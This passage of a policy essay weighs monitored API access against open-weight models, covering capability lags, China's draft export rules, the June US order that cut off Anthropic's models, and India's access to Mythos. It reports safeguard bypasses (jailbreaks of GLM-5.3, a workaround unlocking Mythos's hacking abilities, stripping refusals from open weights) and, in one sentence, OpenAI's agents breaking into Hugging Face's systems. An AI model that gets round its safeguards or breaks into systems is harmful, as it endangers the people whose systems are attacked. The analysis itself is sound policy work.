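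Companies know less about their users than these arguments assume. The June export order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

Stricter checks would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identification, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many are children, and many of the adults have no internet connection, so the checks would exclude far fewer than 800 million. That number would grow as more people got internet access, unless governments issued documents just as quickly. People with valid documents could also fail the checks if the company's software didn't recognise them.

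Under tiered access, a security professional who fails an identity check can lose much of a model's help, according to OpenAI's figures. Vetted users of its Daybreak Blue programme get a version of Astra that completes 92% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. These demonstrations help defenders decide what to fix first. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. But OpenAI is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk, so a Congolese researcher with a valid passport could still be refused because of where she lives.

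Providers could accept other evidence that someone is trustworthy. For example, a university or hospital could vouch for its staff, which OpenAI's biology programme already allows in part by vetting organisations. That would help a nurse whose documents the company's software can't read, but an independent programmer in Kinshasa would need a professional association or a national cybersecurity agency to vouch for her. A national agency would know local institutions better than a company in California does, but it could also deny its critics access.

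## What freely downloadable models do to the bargain

Monitoring can stop misuse only by people who use the monitored service. Someone planning a cyberattack can instead download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can see the requests or close the account. A health ministry that fears losing access to an American API can also switch to an open-weight model, so rules that kept these models from criminals would usually keep them from ministries too.

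Users who leave monitored access for a downloadable model give up more when the best downloadable model is further behind the best monitored one. By most measures from 2026, it is between two and seven months behind.

### How far behind open models are

The newest overall figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). He measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as a given open-weight model on a common index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

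When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends on when someone measures it. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

Other overall measures are in the same range. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

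Public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, compared with four to six months on public ones. Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

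The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison for cyberattacks in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gave a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers the two models' performance on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while freely downloadable models have become more capable.

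Biology carries the gravest risks but has the poorest data. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the research group SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier in both biology and cyber. CAISI tested only whether the model would answer sensitive biological questions, not whether its answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail.

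### Why months are a poor measure of danger

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind overall at its release in July. The British and American institutes then tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a much wider gap. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and asked them to build attacks. The most serious outcome was an attack that could run any code on the target, which the most capable models achieved in 20 cases on average and K3 achieved in none.

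K3 still scored 32% on that test, which gives marks for partial progress, but an attacker may get little from an exploit that stops one step short. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten tries, though the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

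An overall average can hide this kind of difference. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested with its outer safeguards switched off:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
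| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models score near the top of the scale on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a difference to show. On the other two, Mythos Preview scores roughly two to three times as high. The models would seem almost interchangeable if judged only on the exam questions.

A lag of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a model *L* months behind can complete tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months and that the doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the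 ratio would be about three.

A wide gap in a dangerous ability can also close suddenly. About a month after K3 scored zero, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced that ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read the victim's files and steal saved passwords.

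GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier on every measure of cyber ability given here, and it could still do this to a browser with 200 million users. The lag shows how much more a monitored model could do, but not whether the downloadable model is already dangerous.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves. The safeguards that remain in a downloaded model are mostly those trained into it, and users can usually remove its refusals. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. However, CAISI, a US government body, had already found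 that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten exploit-building tasks.

Moonshot tried something harder to undo. It looked for the source of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability and removed some of it before publishing the weights. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the ability was unintended. It came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

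The company then measured the effect of the removal on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to find a way to run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

The removal lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of tasks it failed. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, as The Next Web reported in October, so the model lost only about a sixth of the gain from the new training. The loss was probably small because finding a flaw and fixing one take much the same knowledge, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at programming. Knowledge of how to enhance a virus may be easier to separate from the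 rest of medicine, but Moonshot's experiment doesn't test that.

Removing material from the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because refusal training leaves the ability in the model. Someone with the weights could still teach a model the missing material, since much security research is public, but they would need data, computing power and some skill.

Moonshot also said that, when deciding what to publish, it doesn't want open weights to push the frontier of cyber ability forward. According to Maier, the company says that closed models released three or more months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 is consistent with that. Moonshot's rule limits how fast dangerous abilities spread but doesn't cap them, because the permitted level rises whenever a closed company releases a stronger model.

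Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested its security controls and let selected security partners use the model. This is tiered access that ends when the weights are released. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws but far too short for most hospitals to install the fixes.

### Who builds on open models

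Developers' choices suggest that Chinese open-weight models matter, even though American models drew nearly all the traffic to the major chatbot sites in August 2025. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers in Africa and the wider Global South are increasingly moving from closed American models to Chinese open-weight ones. On Hugging Face, people have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's open models come second with 83,000.

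Both can be true, because the traffic data count visitors to a website and the Hugging Face totals count altered models that people have shared. Neither is a good measure of use in Africa or Asia. An altered model may be a hobbyist's compressed copy that nobody runs, and the Hugging Face totals cover the whole world. Chaudhuri's account of Indian developers using Chinese models gave no numbers.

African developers' reasons are mostly practical. Munga lists affordability, access and agency, meaning control over what they build. She warns against reading the trend as a preference for China, and her best evidence is Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train but need less computing power to run, and they fit on a phone. They can also learn speech,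 which matters where many people can't read well.

None of those reasons depends on a model being near the frontier. The East African farmers in Mozilla's report don't need a frontier model either. They photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. A bargain that restricted only the few most capable open-weight releases would barely affect these users at first. But if it restricted open weights in general, they would lose the models they already build on, and an API could not replace a tool that works offline.

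The two groups won't stay separate forever, because smaller machines eventually become able to run equally capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. If that continues, a clinic or anyone else with one good computer will be able to run something like today's best models by the end of 2027.

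### China's draft export rules

Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing has more say than Washington over whether they keep appearing. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

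Under these rules a Chinese company could sell Kenyans API access to a restricted model without a licence, but would need one to install the same model in a Nairobi data centre. China would then be making the same distinction as supporters of monitored access, between using a model and holding a copy.

Simplified licensing matters more for developers who download models. It suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue, but officials can still refuse a licence. The exemption covers models that are already public, so a Ugandan developer could keep the Qwen model she has but might one day be unable to get its successor. The draft may change before it becomes final. Until then, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

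The United States has so far not restricted open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The Next Web says the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open-source ones. An American ban would have little effect on a Chinese model hosted in a third country.

### The argument from the gap

Monitored access prevents only misuse that requires something a downloadable model can't do. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse AI in a year, and the provider's safeguards stop 90% of those who try on its service. If no downloadable model would serve their purposes, the safeguards prevent 900 cases. If a downloadable model would serve 700 of the 1,000 equally well, and all 700 switch to it, the safeguards prevent only 270. If open models improve until they would serve 900, the number falls to 90, even though the provider's monitoring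 hasn't gotten worse.

The example exaggerates because it treats all misuse as equally serious and assumes that everyone who could switch to an open model does. The worst cases may be among those that need a frontier model. The extortionist and the spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude although open models existed, perhaps because Claude was better or easier to use. Open models were then six to ten months behind on cyber by AISI's measure, and the reasons to stay with a monitored service have weakened since. Open models also cost less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

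Monitoring can still give defenders time even if every ability eventually becomes downloadable. Until then, if the safeguards hold, defenders have stronger tools than attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during Mythos Preview's limited release, before GLM-5.3 arrived. A five-month lag is useful for repairing software but of little use for stockpiling vaccines, so it protects much less against a pathogen.

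Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, The Next Web reports. SaferAI's Papadatos thinks such benefits are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He is probably right about hospitals, but a hospital without access to any good model would adapt even more slowly.

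A developing country that accepts monitored access instead of running an open model gains the difference in capability between the two. If open models are three months behind, a government that turns down the bargain gives up three months of progress and keeps its independence, provided it can pay for the machines. If they were three years behind, refusing would put the country at a serious disadvantage. A narrow gap therefore weakens the bargain for both sides, because the holders of frontier models have less to protect and less to offer. Companies weaken it further when they keep their strongest models internal, because the older models they sell through their APIs are not well ahead of open-weight models, even if the internal ones are.

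### What would keep the gap open

The leading companies would have to keep spending more on computing than their open rivals can. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That large advantage has so far produced a lead of months. Chinese developers make up for part of the computing gap with cheaper methods and probably distillation.

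Companies would also have to make distillation harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at building exploits than at other things. A model trained on another's answers learns little about questions the original refuses, so classifiers that block cyber requests may protect against copying as well as misuse. If so, downloadable models could lag in dangerous abilities even after they catch up in ordinary ones, which would be the best outcome for monitored access. GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on this, because Z.ai trained it to hack using cyber tasks in controlled environments, which didn't require Claude's answers.

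The researcher Nathan Lambert expects the long-run gap between closed and open models to depend more on economics than on ability (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026). Companies with closed models may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which developers who release their models for download don't get. Wide monitored access would then help maintain the gap, since every new customer brings revenue and feedback.

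Open-weight developers would have to keep publishing models that lag behind closed ones, or stop publishing their strongest. Moonshot's rule and China's licences both suggest this could happen, but Moonshot can drop its rule and Beijing may decide that winning over foreign developers matters more. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued. That is doubtful, because copying gets a developer close to the leader but not past it, and AISI found that the gap on cyber did not narrow further between July and December.

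Finally, monitored access depends on nobody stealing and publishing a frontier model's weights. After one successful theft, anyone could download the strongest model that same day, and the company could not get it back by improving its security later.

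## Whether access can be relied on

A country that uses a frontier model without holding a copy depends on the provider to admit its users and keep serving them, and on the provider's government to allow that access. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic chose who could use its strongest model, sold a model with stronger safeguards to the public, and then had to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

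### Who got Mythos Preview

In April about 50 organisations got access to the model Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. The partners Anthropic named were all American and included the bank JPMorgan Chase. Other American banks soon got access while European banks waited, and Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. By 17 April the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns Paytm, were asking to test their own systems with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

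On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but did not name the countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times named 14 of them, which are listed in Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026): eight in Europe, along with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only developing country on the list, and no African or Latin American country appears. The list is incomplete, so there may be another developing country.

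Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few accounts, but it favours global software companies and very populous countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on a payment system that only Kenyans use could not affect 100 million people. A test based on the share of a country's people at risk would rank that system much higher.

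Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. About 200 had them in June, or at most one in a thousand. Anthropic also expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, which left organisations without access little time to prepare. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian consultant, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that selective access produces "unequal readiness", because countries outside the first group learn about the danger later and know less about it. He proposes that developing countries share early warnings and bargain together. A bloc could at least ask for something a small country is unlikely to get alone, such as access for a regional security team that acts on behalf of ten countries.

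### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

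Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

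The models came back in stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the permission of 26 June covered the organisations Lutnick listed in an annex and their foreign employees. An Indian engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an Indian bank could not. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Even then, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners.

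Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, so it would take 49 years to accumulate as much downtime. Most customers could fall back on an older Anthropic model, which made the interruption much less damaging than one would expect from those numbers. The pharmacist in Nairobi would probably have noticed little. The interruption would have seriously disrupted a company that had rebuilt its work around what only Fable 5 could do. There can't have been many such companies after only three days of availability, but a cut-off after two years of use would be far worse.

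### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An administration official gave Axios a more immediate reason: another company said it had jailbroken Mythos. The official said the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". The article also describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

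Anthropic disputes nearly all of this, citing its tests in which weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. It also says Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first called to ask it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, also without giving details. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

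Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the one technique in Amazon's report, but they can't rule out someone else finding a more dangerous one. A government that needs a few weeks to repair its own systems therefore has a reason to ask for delay, even if the first report is minor. But that reason applies to any model of similar ability, and the order covered only one company. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

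Either account gives foreign customers reason to worry about losing access. If the government was right, a jailbreak can be enough to end access, and Anthropic itself says that no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks. If Anthropic was right, a misunderstanding can end access.

The procedure was also unpredictable. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence to export something other companies may still export freely. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending export controls to model access unprecedented. Specialists told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote use of software, which is how nearly all customers use these models, so the department may have lacked the authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told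 Congress in July that such letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from other departments. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he warned the government has "tools at our disposal" if companies don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

Shutting down American accounts probably helped foreigners get the model back. Because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, American companies lost Fable 5 too, and they had influence in Washington. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent the Commerce Department twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked about the legal basis, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access, but not about customers abroad. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners,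 and fewer Americans would have had a reason to complain. Most plans for safer access include identity checks, which would make it easier to exclude a country without inconveniencing anyone at home.

### India's seven months

India wanted access from the start and had more to offer than most countries. Its government was already negotiating with Washington and Anthropic in April. In May, before Indian officials had the model, companies including Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing sensitive financial and government software for flaws that Mythos might find, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). Infosys was particularly concerned about Finacle, its widely used banking software.

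Reports conflict about who in India first got access to Glasswing. In early June, unnamed sources told the news agency PTI that the first Indian members numbered fewer than ten and included both government agencies and private firms (Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026)). A month later, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said India was still talking to the United States about access to Glasswing. Both statements could be true if a few agencies had joined but CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, had not. Neither Anthropic nor PTI's sources named the agencies, so it is hard to be sure.

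In the meantime, CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other models to look for flaws and practised the procedures they would need for Mythos. Reports differ on what officials' estimate of 60–70% measures. On 3 July, Krishnan said existing models could do 60–70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the substitutes offered. Neither article explains how the figure was measured.

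The first version is more plausible, since much of the work in a security review is routine. But it doesn't mean the substitutes provide 60–70% of the protection. Suppose Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in a banking system and the substitutes find 65. Fixing those 65 is well worth doing, but an attacker with a model like Mythos needs only one of the other 35. Those 35 are also likely to be the subtle ones, which a human reviewer would miss too.

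Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that CERT-In had access by early November. That was seven months after Anthropic announced the model. Officials said they would use it slowly, on the principle that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". By November anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own, so criminals could get a capable offensive tool before the agency got its strongest defensive one.

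The negotiations worked, but slowly. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, partners with the US on chip supply chains and has a large software industry. A country with none of those advantages might have waited much longer, and most such countries have no reported access.

India also obtained a promise. At a summit in Washington in late June, its delegation raised the possibility of the United States using access as a "kill switch". In an interview for *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026), Krishnan afterwards described an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and said he thought it was an assurance. It covers only access already given, so it did not help CERT-In, which had none for another four months. The account comes from the Indian side, and Krishnan cited no written text, deadline or remedy. The next day the Commerce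 Department restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only.

### What people did when the models went off

Some customers left quickly. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Anthropic's move to India*, reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek. Chinese open models also took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models. The ranking doesn't show how many people left because of the shutdown, since OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily and Chinese models were already cheaper. Switching would have taken longer than a weekend for a customer such as a hospital that had tested one model for a year.

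Technology executives quoted in *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026) saw no direct impact in India yet but urged organisations to treat the order as a warning. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon" and renewed his call for self-reliance (*Sridhar Vembu urges India to build sovereign AI after US Anthropic curbs* (2026)).

The government responded within three days. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, and began planning computing infrastructure under domestic control, Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, also reports proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, and calls to use open and Chinese models. The fund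 would spend nearly five times as much each year as the ₹103.7 billion the government has allocated to the entire IndiaAI Mission, but less than 1% of what five American technology companies plan to spend in 2026. India could run open models for a great many people with that money, but it could not expect to match frontier models.

In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argues that India should not try, because it lacks the computing power and the chip industry, and its real strength is a market no AI company can ignore. He cites a survey in which 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Companies do want that market, but the US government stopped the service in June, at considerable cost to an American company. A large market gives India more influence over Anthropic than over the Commerce Department. It may have helped to get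 the assurance and the eventual access for CERT-In, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running on 13 June.

Hosting a model inside India would not have kept it available either, because the June order restricted who could use the models, wherever the computers were. Indian customers can already use Anthropic's models on computers that Amazon operates in India, which helps banks and hospitals comply with rules about where data must stay.

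### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Cut-offs of this kind are older than frontier AI. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost access to their email and Teams accounts, and the company said it could not reach its own data. Nayara runs a refinery that processes 400,000 barrels a day and has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global.

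Microsoft, an American company, had suspended services in India to Nayara, an Indian company, because of European sanctions. Nayara objected that Microsoft had relied on its own reading of the sanctions, and that nothing in American or Indian law required the suspension. It turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*) and went to the Delhi High Court, claiming breach of contract. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued a notice, before the hearing. WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls journal, reports that the court also allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

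This case is encouraging for customers up to a point. Nayara had a contract, a court with power over Microsoft's Indian business, and a supplier that was free to reverse its decision. Anthropic was not free to do so in June, because Lutnick had threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. A judge in Delhi might have ordered it to serve an Indian customer, but could not have protected its staff in San Francisco from prosecution. Nayara could also replace its email with something nearly as good, while a customer who loses access to a frontier model may find nothing as good for the hardest tasks.

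### Slower ways to lose access

Most loss of access will be less dramatic than this. Some people never have access because they live in a country the provider doesn't serve. OpenAI's list of excluded countries was short in early 2025, but a company can lengthen its list without asking anyone, and officials can lengthen it by imposing sanctions. A government deciding whether to rely on an API for its tax office or hospitals has to consider its relations with Washington over the next ten years, including under future presidents.

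Price can exclude people even in countries the provider serves. Providers generally charge in dollars, so the service becomes more expensive when the local currency falls. If the Ethiopian birr lost a third of its value while local incomes and the provider's prices stayed the same, the cost of moderate API use would rise from the 17% of monthly GDP per person that Dennis and colleagues found to about 26%. Falling prices for older models should offset some of this, though the newest models tend to be more expensive.

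A provider can also move its best model out of the ordinary subscription. When Fable 5 returned in July, most paying subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance, but only for a week. After that, Anthropic charged for it separately. A company short of computing power has good reasons to do this, but a school that has budgeted for a fixed monthly fee must then find more money or go back to an older model.

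Providers eventually retire old models, because running them takes up computers that could serve new ones. Suppose a health ministry needs six months to check a model's advice on malaria, and the provider gives two months' notice before replacing it. Unless the ministry has already started checking the replacement, it will spend four months either using a model it hasn't finished checking or going without one. A provider could fix this at little expense by giving longer notice, or by letting a few public institutions keep the old version for a year. Ministries can also reduce the problem by reusing their test questions, since writing good ones is most of the work.

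### What could bind a provider's government

A contract with the provider can cover most of these slower problems. The provider can promise a price in local currency, a minimum period before it retires a model, and the return of the customer's data. But it can't promise to continue the service if its own government orders it to stop. A contract could at most require the provider to pay for a substitute in that case, and companies may be reluctant to insure customers against decisions they don't control.

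So the important promise would have to come from the government that can issue the order, in practice usually the American one. Buyers of reactor fuel have long had a similar problem with supplier governments. A general guarantee of access would give buyers little protection, because any government would insist on an exception for national security, and the June order was a national security order. The strength of the guarantee would depend on how narrow that exception is.

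The June events suggest that access terms could require the supplier's government to state which ability worries it, and to restrict that ability before withdrawing a whole model. This was technically possible with Fable 5, which already sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The government could have ordered Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks, while the pharmacist went on asking Fable 5 about medicines. A jailbreak could still have disguised a cybersecurity question as something else, but a temporary, stricter filter would have reduced that risk. Rasser also argues for an option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

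Another term could make an emergency restriction lapse after, say, 14 days unless the US government gave its reasons to a small panel. The panel would include people from the recipient countries and have clearance to see the evidence. The four members of Congress asked who decides whether to restore access, on what criteria and by when. An agreement could specify all three in advance. The panel might have no power to overrule the government, but officials may draft an order more carefully if they know they will have to explain it within two weeks.

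Putting the same limits in American law would help. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The members of Congress also noted that the government must already consult across departments and give public notice before it controls an emerging technology, and asked whether the Commerce Department had done so. If Congress applied this requirement to orders against AI models, American companies could enforce it in court, which would also benefit their foreign customers. But Congress could later repeal the law, and courts often defer to the executive on national security.

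The European Union has tried using its own law instead. According to Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*, a spokesperson said the EU's AI Office would make sure to get access to models if needed once it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. That could let European regulators examine a model, but it would not oblige the US government to let European hospitals use one. If a small country made the same demand, companies might leave its market rather than comply.

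A recipient country can also make a cut-off less damaging, but adding a second American provider gives only limited protection because one US order could stop both. Suppose that in any year there is a 4% chance of a US order stopping all American frontier models for foreigners, and a separate 1% chance that a given company stops service for its own reasons. With one American provider, the chance of losing access is about 5%. With two, the chance of losing access to both is still just over 4%. The June order named only Anthropic, but *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that a new OpenAI model also had only a limited release on the day the government let Mythos 5 back into some American organisations.

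If the second supplier were outside American jurisdiction and had an independent 5% risk, the chance of losing both would fall to about one in 400. An open-weight model downloaded to a domestic server would be at least as well protected from foreign orders, though weaker at difficult tasks. A backup might also make the American service more dependable, because the US government would gain less by threatening a country that can manage without the service, and would have more reason to worry about losing customers permanently.

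## What monitoring costs a country in sovereignty

Even a provider that never cuts anyone off learns a great deal about its customers. It has to store and compare users' questions to notice when someone has split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking ones, so it also keeps the questions that ministries and hospitals ask. A month of questions from a health ministry might reveal an outbreak before the minister announces it, even if a single question about drug interactions would reveal little.

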